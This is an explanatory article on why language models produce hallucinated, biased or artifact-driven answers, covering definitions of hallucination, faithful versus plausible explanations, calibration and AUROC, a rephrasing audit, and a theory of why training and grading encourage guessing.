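# Explaining Language Model Outputs to Users When They May Be Hallucinated, Biased or Shaped by Artifacts

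## What hallucinations and artifacts are, and what it means to explain an output

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of existing writing. Chat services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, summarise documents and get advice on health, money and the law. The answers are fluent and often correct, but some contain invented facts, and others would have been different if another person had asked or if the same person had put the question in a different order. The text does not show which answers have these problems.

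Explainable AI is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It predates today's language-model chatbots, and much of the earlier work tried to explain why a program had classified or recommended something. Language models changed the problem because they already answer in ordinary sentences and supply reasons on request. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (Herrera, 2025) points out that an answer in plain language still doesn't explain how the model arrived at it. According to *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024), such an explanation is useful in practice because fluent text that is not factual is hard to verify, and a good explanation could help a reader find the errors.

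### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In the main phase of training, developers run trillions of tokens from web pages, books, computer code and encyclopaedia articles through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next token.

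When a user types a question, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) gives the standard formula, in which the probability of a token with score z is e^(z/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over every token in the vocabulary. T is the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the draw is.

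In an invented example, the text so far ends with "the notice period is", and only three tokens can come next: "one" with a score of 2, "two" with 1 and "three" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "one" to about 87%, and raising it to 2 lowers that probability to about 51%.

A language model outputs a full set of probabilities for the next word, and picking a word from it is a separate decision. For this reason, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) objects to the common phrase that a model predicts the next best word. The separate decision is also why the same question can get different answers. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI researchers describe asking a widely used chatbot for a colleague's birthday and getting three different dates,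 all wrong.

The 67% in the example is the probability that "one" comes next in a text like this, not the probability that the law requires one month. The two are often correlated, because true statements that many people repeat leave strong patterns in the training text. But as OpenAI notes, the training text doesn't label each statement as true or false. The loop that generates the answer has no step that could add such a label either, so it uses the same arithmetic to produce a sentence about a real statute and a sentence about an imaginary one.

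Developers add to this basic design. Later training rewards correct answers where a computer can check them, such as in mathematics and programming. Many chat services can also search the web. Schneider describes a separate program that runs the search and pastes the results into the prompt, with an instruction to answer from them. The model then draws tokens exactly as before, but with a longer prompt. Unless someone builds a further check, nothing compares the finished sentence with the page it came from.

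### Hallucination, bias and artifact

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as true. Definitions vary. For example, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, count only confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable "I'm not sure" attached is not a hallucination. Under any of the usual definitions, a hallucinated statement doesn't match the facts or the document it is supposed to reflect. A reader with access to those facts or that document can identify the hallucination from a single answer.

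Bias here means a systematic shift in output caused by some attribute of the input, such as the writer's dialect or apparent age, whether or not the shift is unfair or the answer is wrong. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took real conversations between people and chatbots, added a question to the end of each, and compared the answers across groups of users. The questions covered legal rights, medical symptoms, government benefits, salaries and politically charged facts, and the correct answer never depended on who was asking. For some of these subjects, the two models they tested, Llama3 and Qwen3, gave significantly different responses to Black and White users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. They scored the answers for consistency but not correctness. Both models are now well behind the best available, so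 the figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of its present size.

An artifact is a regularity in a model's output that comes from accidents of its training data, training method or prompt format, and has nothing to do with the task. The standard example is a preference for answers in a certain position on a list. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) measured this preference by moving the correct answer to every question in a large multiple-choice test to position A, then to B, C and D. A model that responded only to content would score the same each time. The score of the smallest model tested, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by 15 percentage points when it answered directly, and by 57 points when the prompt also contained five worked examples. GPT-5.2's score varied by 4 and 2 points in the same two conditions, and models that reason at length before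 answering were almost unaffected by position.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models still tend to pick candidates near the front of long lists (up to 160 candidates in its tests), even when the numbering runs backwards. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds the same preference in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and warns that they can pass it on to the models they help train.

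Most researchers call this preference "position bias", which shows how loosely the field uses its terms. "Bias" describes what an output varies with, and "artifact" describes where a pattern came from, so one fault can be both. For example, if a model gives better answers to people who write formally because its training text was mostly formal, that is both a bias towards formal writers and an artifact of the data.

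### A tenant's question

This example, including the country and its laws, is invented. A tenant who wants to move out asks a chatbot whether the landlord must get one, two or three months' notice. The chatbot answers that one month is enough under section 12 of the Residential Notice Act 1994. Its explanation is that the tenant pays rent monthly and the Act ties the notice period to the rent period, so the notice period is one month.

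The Residential Notice Act does not exist, so the citation is a hallucination. Barolo lists plausible but fabricated references among the errors that occur when common token patterns dominate. The answer also reflects a bias, because the model would have answered "two months" if the tenant had asked the same question in informal English instead of careful standard English. The model favors whichever option comes first, which is an artifact, and it would have answered "two months" if that option had been listed first. The explanation mentions none of this and instead gives coherent legal reasoning about the nonexistent law.

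If one month is correct under a different, real law, the tenant has an answer that is true partly by luck and a citation that is false.

A few minutes searching the statute book would show the tenant that the citation is false. No one can detect the other two faults from a single answer, however carefully they read it. To find them, the tenant would have to ask again several times, in a different style and with the options in a different order, because the answers vary even when the question doesn't change.

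*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several ways to generate an explanation. In the simplest, the model answers first and then writes an explanation that depends on the question and the answer. Each token of the explanation the tenant received is therefore a likely continuation of a text that already contains "one month". If the model had sampled "two months" instead, the same process could have produced an equally tidy argument for that answer.

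### Grounds, causes and warnings

If the tenant asks "why one month?", the question can mean several things. The tenant may want grounds for believing the answer, such as the text of the law that applies, or only a warning about where the answer is likely to fail. A developer who has to repair the model, or a regulator who suspects unequal treatment, needs to know what caused the model to produce "one" and not "two".

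What caused an answer can easily differ from what justifies it. The real statute would be excellent grounds for the answer, yet it played no part in producing it. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) makes the same distinction in its definitions, separating an accurate description of a model's decision process from a sound argument for the right answer. Conversely, "The answer is one month largely because you put that option first" would be a true statement of a cause, but it gives the tenant no reason to believe the answer and, if anything, a reason to doubt it.

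An explanation can alert users to wrong outputs without showing how the model produced them. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical system that highlights the words on which its decision supposedly rested. It highlights random meaningful words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted punctuation makes an answer look suspicious, but the highlights don't show how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that better performance by users is no evidence that an explanation is true to the model.

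### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation identifies the factors that produced the output. A plausible explanation is one that people find convincing, which they may do whether or not it is faithful and, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) puts it, "regardless of whether the model was correct". The tenant's explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst case when the stakes are high. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

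People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's decision process by judging the explanation's quality. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. Researchers cannot observe the decision process directly either. Developers can inspect every number inside a model, but Sun notes that agreement between an explanation and some selected internal signals may cover only part of the computation. Most tests are therefore indirect. A common one inserts a word into the input, looks for cases where the word changes the answer, and checks whether the explanation mentions it. In the tenant's case, a tester would reorder the options, see the answer change, and find that the explanation doesn't mention order. Experiments on real models have repeatedly shown that explanations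 leave things out, but such tests cannot show that an explanation is complete, since there may be other factors that nobody thought to vary.

An explanation probably can't be completely faithful, because one short enough to read has to leave out most of a calculation that involves billions of numbers. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation that mentioned the effect of option order but omitted the effect of formal English would still be more faithful than the legal argument the tenant got.

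### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. The tenant trusts the chatbot by believing it and relies on it by writing to the landlord to give one month's notice. Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. For example, a person may distrust a system but still have to use it because they are short of time or can't afford a lawyer.

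Appropriate reliance means following a system's correct answers and rejecting its wrong ones. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) call accepting incorrect advice "over-reliance" and rejecting correct advice "under-reliance". Someone who accepts everything from a system that is right nine times out of ten will do well on average, but Raees and Papangelis would not call that appropriate reliance, because the person is merely complying. Their review of 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance found that researchers still do not agree on how to measure it.

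The tenant's case shows one reason why this is hard. If one month is correct, acting on the answer will look appropriate to a researcher who compares the decision with the facts. But the tenant had no way to tell this answer from a wrong one, and would have followed a wrong one just as readily.

### What a confidence score can tell a user

One way to help the tenant is to attach a number to each answer, such as "60% confident". This number can be good or bad in two ways that are easy to confuse.

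Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model gives 60% confidence to a large set of answers, 60% of them should be right. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates correct answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence for every answer. This model is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use its scores to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

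The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the model that always reports 60%, every comparison is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

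A second invented model also gets 60 answers right out of 100. It reports 90% confidence on 50 of the answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% on the other 50, of which 15 are right. This model is perfectly calibrated too. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher score in 1,575 pairs, and the scores tie in 750. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

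| | Always reports 60% | Reports 90% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Calibration | Perfect | Perfect |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.81 |

Conversely, a confidence score can perfectly separate correct answers from wrong ones and still mislead users. A model that reported 99% for every correct answer and 98% for every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, but a user who took these scores literally would believe nearly every answer.

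Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for real models answering factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, so the second invented model is near the upper end of what a user can expect. Even with that model, a person who accepted only the answers marked 90% would accept 5 wrong answers and reject 15 right ones.

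## How surveys define and classify hallucination

Researchers define hallucination in different ways. Some count true statements as hallucinations if the source document doesn't support them. Others exclude false statements that the model marked as uncertain. Users therefore learn little from a report that a chatbot hallucinates in, say, 5% of its answers unless they know what was counted.

### The term before chatbots

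Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the word to computer vision, where it first meant usefully adding plausible detail to a picture, for example to sharpen a blurred image or fill in a missing patch. It took on a negative sense when researchers applied it to captioning programs that mentioned objects that weren't in the photograph. Researchers in machine translation and automatic summarisation used it for similar failures. In most of the translation literature, it referred only to output with no connection to the source sentence.

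Ji and colleagues wrote before the release of ChatGPT and covered all these tasks together. They define hallucination in general as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content. They defend the psychological term by analogy. A person who hallucinates perceives something unreal as real, and hallucinated text reads as though it were based on a real source.

"Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation" distinguishes two types of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, a news article says that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is neither supported nor contradicted by the source. For example, the same article discusses the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine without mentioning China, but the summary says that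 China has already started clinical trials of one.

The statement about China could well be true, but checking it would require another source, such as a newspaper archive. A summariser can add such facts because it learned from far more text than the article, and Ji and colleagues note that these additions can make a summary more informative. Most researchers still treat them with caution because nothing in the summary shows the reader which facts came from elsewhere. Ji and colleagues also count it as a hallucination when a model reproduces a real person's phone number from its training text, even though the number is genuine, because the source didn't contain it.

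This scheme needs a source, which depends on the task. For a summary, it is the document; for a program that turns sports statistics into sentences, it is the table of figures; and for a chatbot, it may be the earlier conversation. In question answering, according to Ji and colleagues, researchers mostly treat world knowledge as the source. This stretches the scheme a good deal, because the only extrinsic hallucinations left are statements that nobody can check. The tenant in the earlier example supplied no document, so nothing in the prompt could contradict "section 12 of the Residential Notice Act 1994", but the citation is false when checked against the whole body of law.

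### Factuality and source faithfulness

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, reorganised the categories for general-purpose chatbots. They argue that because people ask these systems open questions on any subject, most hallucinations are now factual errors, and a scheme built for summaries and translations no longer fits. In their scheme, a factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or supplied material, or contradicts itself. "Faithfulness" here mainly means source faithfulness, and it does not refer to whether an explanation is faithful to the model's calculation.

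| Type in Huang and colleagues | Their example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality: contradiction | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone | Alexander Graham Bell did |
| Factuality: fabrication | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the Parisian tiger | The animal never existed |
| Faithfulness: instruction | Asked to translate "What is the capital of France?" into Spanish, the model answers "Paris" | It didn't translate the question |
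| Faithfulness: context | The Nile rises in the mountain ranges of central Africa | The supplied text says the Great Lakes region |
| Faithfulness: logic | 2x = 8, so x = 3 | Dividing by 2 gives 4 |

These types differ in what a user needs to notice them. A user can spot the arithmetic error in the answer itself and the error about the Nile by rereading the supplied text, but needs an outside source to check the claim about the telephone. The Parisian tiger is harder still to detect, because the user has to infer from a failed search that it never existed.

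Like Ji and colleagues' definition, Huang and colleagues' includes some true statements, such as the answer "Paris." *Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024) describes how earlier researchers separated output that conflicts with the user's input from output that conflicts with its context. Huang and colleagues merged these two categories and added logical inconsistency to form one broad group.

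They also distinguish hallucination from bias, which shows up as stereotypes and social inequality, but say that some cases are both. In their example, a user asks for a summary of a news item about a Dr. Kim who works on quantum computing, and the model writes "Dr. Kim from South Korea". This is bias because the name influenced the output, and hallucination because the item never mentions a country. A fact-checker would find no error if Dr. Kim happened to be South Korean.

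### One label with several meanings

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey of large AI models, also adopts the split between factuality and faithfulness, with much the same subtypes. The older terms are still used, but their meaning has changed. Ji and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as one that the supplied source can neither confirm nor contradict. Huang and colleagues restate the definition to require that external knowledge bases can't do so either, which would exclude a true fact that any encyclopaedia confirms. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, adds that the text is inconsistent with the model's training data and describes the category as introducing things that don't exist in reality. Cossio still uses the claim about Chinese vaccine trials as an example, although Ji and colleagues chose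 it because the article left its truth open.

Cossio also changes the Ebola example so that the summary says the FDA rejected the vaccine, and uses it to illustrate both intrinsic and faithfulness hallucination. Cossio acknowledges that these categories overlap and considers the lack of a unified framework a serious obstacle to comparing results. The taxonomy's 14 types are based on different principles. "Temporal" errors are grouped by subject, "ethical" errors by the kind of harm, and "code generation" errors by task. A false accusation against a professor that cites a nonexistent article is both an ethical violation and a fabrication.

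*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) differs in counting even a factually correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the training data supports it, on the grounds that the model had no proper basis for it. Philosophers might agree, since a lucky guess isn't knowledge. But users of commercial chatbots can't apply this definition because they can't search the training data.

Another way to classify hallucinations is by origin. In *Hallucinations in LLMs*, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026) sort them by whether they arise from the training data, the training process or the generation of the answer, and allow one hallucination to have causes at several stages. This helps developers decide what to repair, but it doesn't help readers recognise a false sentence, since the same sentence could come from any of the three stages.

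### Errors inside the reasoning

Recent surveys extend the word "hallucination" to mistakes in a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many current models write before the final answer. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "logic-based hallucination" for output whose facts may be correct but whose inferences are not. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls such errors "reasoning hallucinations" and warns that they are harder to detect because they occur in an argument that looks valid. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds patterns specific to long reasoning, such as loops that repeat the same flaw and final answers that contradict the preceding reasoning.

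Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 312 papers and reports. They point out that the same wrong answer can come from an unsupported premise, an invalid inference, the reuse of an earlier mistake or a conflict between the answer and the visible reasoning, and that each calls for a different repair. In the tenant's case, the inference from the Act is valid but the premise is unsupported, so looking up the Act would help more than rereading the logic. If the tenant then asked for a letter to the landlord and the letter cited the Act, it would reuse the mistake, and correcting the first answer would not correct the letter.

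Yu and colleagues classify claims as supported, unsupported or unknown. When a user asks for an answer based on a particular document, a claim without support in that document is a failure. In an open search it isn't, because failing to find a source doesn't show that a claim is false. Some providers show all of the model's reasoning, but others show nothing or only a summary, which doesn't reveal what happened in the steps it omits.

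People find it hard to agree on hallucinations in a model's reasoning, even when they can see every step. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026), two annotators looked for hallucinations in the reasoning that models produced while designing software diagrams. They agreed less often on faults within the reasoning than on mismatches with the user's request or the finished code. An annotator can find a mismatch by comparing two texts, but has to judge whether a reasoning step is sound.

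### An audit of 91 papers and a rephrasing test

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined how consistently researchers use the term "hallucination". They collected the 91 text-based papers with the word in their titles from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by definition. The most common definition, used in 40% of the papers, included any factual error, however confident the model sounded. Another 35% limited the term to confident errors, 21% to text that was unfaithful to a supplied source, and 4% to text that contradicted itself.

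They also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers, who answered before learning the study's hypotheses. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. When asked which distinctions matter most, 19 chose the one between a model that lacks the relevant knowledge and one that misapplies it. The respondents were a small sample of volunteers, but the audit similarly found that only 23% of the papers treated detecting hallucinations and estimating uncertainty as different tasks.

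Kim and colleagues themselves, like Yona and colleagues, count only confident errors. Their argument is that "I don't know" tells the reader to check, whereas a flat false statement doesn't. They then ask the model the same question in other words, without adding any hints, and give each question that it originally failed to answer correctly one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion: at least one version of the question gets the right answer.
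- Expressed uncertainty: no version gets the right answer, and the model admits doubt on at least one.
- Confabulation: every version gets a wrong answer, and the model never admits doubt.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they often reply "two", although they know it was Noah.

Suppose the law in the tenant's country requires two months' notice, but the chatbot has answered "one month". A tester then asks the question in ten other ways, some in informal English and some with the options in a different order. If any of the ten replies is "two months", the error is a semantic illusion. If the replies are a mixture of "one month" and "three months", all with no sign of uncertainty, it is a confabulation, even though they disagree. If none is correct but at least one expresses doubt, the label is expressed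 uncertainty. An eleventh version might still produce "two months" and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but more versions can't do the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count of confabulations as an upper limit on the knowledge that rephrasing can't elicit.

The tenant's question also shows a weakness in the test. A model choosing at random among three options would have a 98% chance of answering "two months" at least once in ten tries, and would then be wrongly classified as having the knowledge. Kim and colleagues used trivia questions with short open answers, such as names and dates, where lucky guesses are much rarer.

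They tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with no access to documents or the web. They combined up to 30 rewordings of each question with several instructions and several randomness settings. The labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings. The researchers then repeated the labelling with one extra instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

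| Share of questions answered wrongly | Without the invitation | With the invitation |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

Most of the apparent confabulations became admissions of doubt once the prompt allowed them. This is encouraging, but the labels apply to questions, not to the answers a particular user receives. Under the formal rule, a question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model hedges in any tested condition, so someone who asks it plainly may still get a confident false answer. Conversely, if a model replies "I don't know" to the original question and answers a reworded version correctly, the label is semantic illusion, which Kim and colleagues count as a hallucination even though the model never said anything false.

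Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Seven of the detectors rely on signs of uncertainty, and they gave their highest average hallucination scores to expressed uncertainty, which isn't hallucination under the study's definition. With the invitation in place, these detectors missed 50% of the remaining confabulations and 31% of the expressed uncertainty. Results varied widely between methods. Signals from inside the model worked better on confabulations than signs of doubt in its wording did, as one would expect when the wording contains no doubt.

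Correction rates were more uneven. Methods based on uncertainty repaired about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge repaired about 20% of confabulations. Finding confabulations hard to fix may seem circular, since they are defined as errors that rephrasing can't fix. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't rephrase anything. This only partly answers the objection, because a question that a model gets wrong in 30 different wordings is probably just hard for that model, and most methods would do worse on hard questions.

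Asking again in different words can show a user that an answer is unstable, but it often won't supply the right one. In the typical semantic illusion, the two models answered correctly on only 13% and 17% of the rewordings, so a second attempt would usually produce another wrong answer. These proportions may be quite different for the much larger models people use today, especially with web search.

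### Hallucination, confabulation, fabrication or bullshit

Each of the competing terms suggests a different explanation of the error. A model samples the tokens of true and false sentences by the same procedure. The term "hallucination" is therefore misleading, since it suggests a fault of perception, as if the model normally sees the facts and occasionally has a lapse.

"Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients give to fill gaps in their memory, without intending to deceive. Applied to a model, it implies that the model lacked the knowledge. Kim and colleagues object that this is true of only some errors, since most wrong answers in their tests became right under some other wording. They therefore keep "hallucination" as the general term and use "confabulation" for one type.

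In an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". The word describes the output without specifying its cause. It fits the Residential Notice Act well, but fits a wrong date for a real event less well. In everyday English it also implies intent, which a false statement alone can't establish. Yu and colleagues reserve "deception" for cases with evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation, and note that even a persistent or self-contradictory falsehood is not such evidence.

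Some critics prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for its truth. Unlike the other terms, it also applies to correct answers. But it understates developers' efforts to make models more accurate, such as rewarding correct answers in training or adding a search engine.

Lamba and colleagues compare model errors with several human failings, including confabulation and suggestibility. They offer these comparisons as aids to understanding, not as claims that models think like people. That seems the right way to take all four words, and a user can't learn from any of them why a particular answer is wrong.

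### What surveys of explainability ask for

Surveys of explainable AI treat hallucination mainly as a reason people need explanations. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes local explanations, which account for a particular output, from research on a model's inner workings. A local explanation can combine marking the prompt words that mattered most, a description in ordinary language, the chain of thought and the documents the system retrieved. A retrieved document can give the user grounds for believing an answer, while marking words in the prompt is an attempt to identify what caused it.

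Schneider sets out what a good explanation of generated content should offer. The requirement most relevant to hallucination is verifiability, meaning that the explanation should help people check the output. If people can't check the explanation and have to trust it, a bad one may lead them to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Schneider also considers how much effort checking takes. By this standard, the chatbot's false citation is at least useful in that the tenant can look it up in minutes. A vaguer explanation, such as "notice periods generally follow rent periods", would be harder to disprove.

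Interactivity matters because generated outputs are complex. A program that approves or refuses a loan makes one decision, but a page of text contains thousands of small ones, and no explanation can cover them all. Schneider therefore wants users to be able to choose what to ask about, so that the tenant could ask where the Act came from and ignore the choice of greeting. Explanations should also convey how uncertain the system is and let people trace the data and companies behind an output.

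Some of these demands conflict. For example, an honest explanation can be a security risk. Schneider describes a price negotiation experiment in which people asked a language model for its decision criteria and exploited the answer to get a better deal.

Models often write their own explanations, and Schneider warns that these are subject to hallucination and poor reasoning like any other output. Atakishiyev and colleagues say it remains unclear whether the chain of thought a user reads is what led to the answer. An explanation can therefore be false, like the reference to the Act, or unfaithful to what led to the answer, or both. Yu and colleagues call this kind of faithfulness "process faithfulness" and distinguish it from factual accuracy because the two need different checks.

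Atakishiyev and colleagues hope that good explanations will foster trust. Appropriate reliance is a safer goal for a system that hallucinates, because an explanation that makes the tenant believe a wrong answer also increases trust.

### What a survey can settle

A survey can show which definitions are in use and which questions nobody has tested properly, but its coverage depends on how its authors chose their material. Lamba and colleagues narrowed 157 articles to 30, dropping 58 because they couldn't get the full text. They acknowledge that this focused selection may miss newer or more specialised techniques. Yu and colleagues likewise describe their 312 sources as a curated collection rather than a census.

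Surveys reach different conclusions about whether reasoning models hallucinate more than others, depending on how they read their sources. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites evaluations that consistently found higher rates in reasoning models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reports a dispute, with some evidence that a complete course of later training reduces hallucination while a partial one increases it. Yu and colleagues asked more narrowly whether anyone had shown that one specific change, with everything else held equal, improves a model's reasoning and makes its facts less reliable. They found no such demonstration in the 58 sources they examined. Many studies compare whole systems that differ in their data, rewards and training methods, so a higher error rate in one of them doesn't show that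 reasoning was the cause. Yu and colleagues add that this lack of proof doesn't rule out harm.

Surveys can't fix inconsistent definitions in the studies they collect. If one study counts hedged errors and another leaves them out, their hallucination rates measure different things, and an average of the two has no clear meaning. Even within one study, by Kim and colleagues, adding one sentence to the instructions changed the label on most of the confabulations.

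## Theory: why models guess and why the guesses look like knowledge

When a chatbot lacks a fact, it often invents one instead of saying so. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The first phase of training pushes a model towards some false statements even if everything in its training text is true, and the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. The paper, published in *Nature*, revises a 2025 study that the same four researchers wrote for OpenAI.

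### From writing text to judging it

In pretraining, the main phase of training, a model learns to match the probabilities of ordinary language. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. As OpenAI pointed out in 2025, a model could then avoid mistakes by answering "I don't know" to everything or by repeating its training text word for word. Neither model would match those probabilities, so Kalai and colleagues have to prove that a model that does match them will make errors.

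The proof uses the language model as a judge of statements. Take all plausible texts of some kind and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The judge sees an equal mixture of valid texts, drawn as they occur in the training distribution, and errors picked at random, and has to say which are which. A language model can take this test without any further training. It accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

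error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model writes is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong. A judge with no idea gets about half wrong, so doubling this rate puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
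- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution. It measures a weak form of calibration, which concerns the probabilities of whole texts and not the confidence a model states to a user.

The factor of 2 comes from comparing the two tasks. If the model accepts an error, it writes that text with probability above 1/|E|. The same text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the judging test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the model rejects valid texts, the argument needs δ to be small, so that the rejected texts as a group have about the same total probability in the model as in the training distribution. The valid texts in that group have a total probability of at most |V|/|E| in the model, since none is above the cut-off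 of 1/|E|, and the rest of the group's probability must fall on errors.

Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in a model's training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. With δ at 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

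The theorem does not force errors on a model that always says "I don't know". Such a model puts all its probability on a reply that the training distribution would not give here, so δ is 1 and the minimum error rate drops below zero. Under the theorem, then, a model can stop hallucinating if it stops matching the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down. Later training can move the model away from the training distribution, and they think it should.

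### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. For these, Kalai and colleagues replace the misclassification rate with the singleton rate, which is easier to calculate. The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples.

The idea goes back to a method Alan Turing developed for estimating how much a sample leaves out. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are not in the data, and a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of the questions wrong.

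The exact result subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate: δ, 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for a sample of N training examples. With a million examples, the last correction is 12 percentage points, which would remove most of the 20%. With 100 million, it is 1.5 points, and the guaranteed minimum for birthdays is about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate stays close to the singleton rate, so a well-calibrated model need not do much worse than that on such facts.

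Country capitals appear many times in any large text collection, and models rarely get them wrong. The theory has more trouble explaining errors in references to books and articles. Authors and publishers repeat these references in many places, so their singleton rate should be low, but models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a poor model rather than missing data, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. To show how a poor model causes errors, they use the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't choose between "her mind" and "his mind" and gets at least half of these sentences wrong, however much text it is trained on.

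The theory also helps explain why the guesses look like knowledge. Grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well. When it lacks a particular fact, it can still write the surrounding text correctly. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and another described an investment fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. Similarly, the tenant's false citation, "Section 12 of the Residential Notice Act 1994", has a title, a year and a section number in the right places, but no such Act exists.

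### How grading rewards a guess

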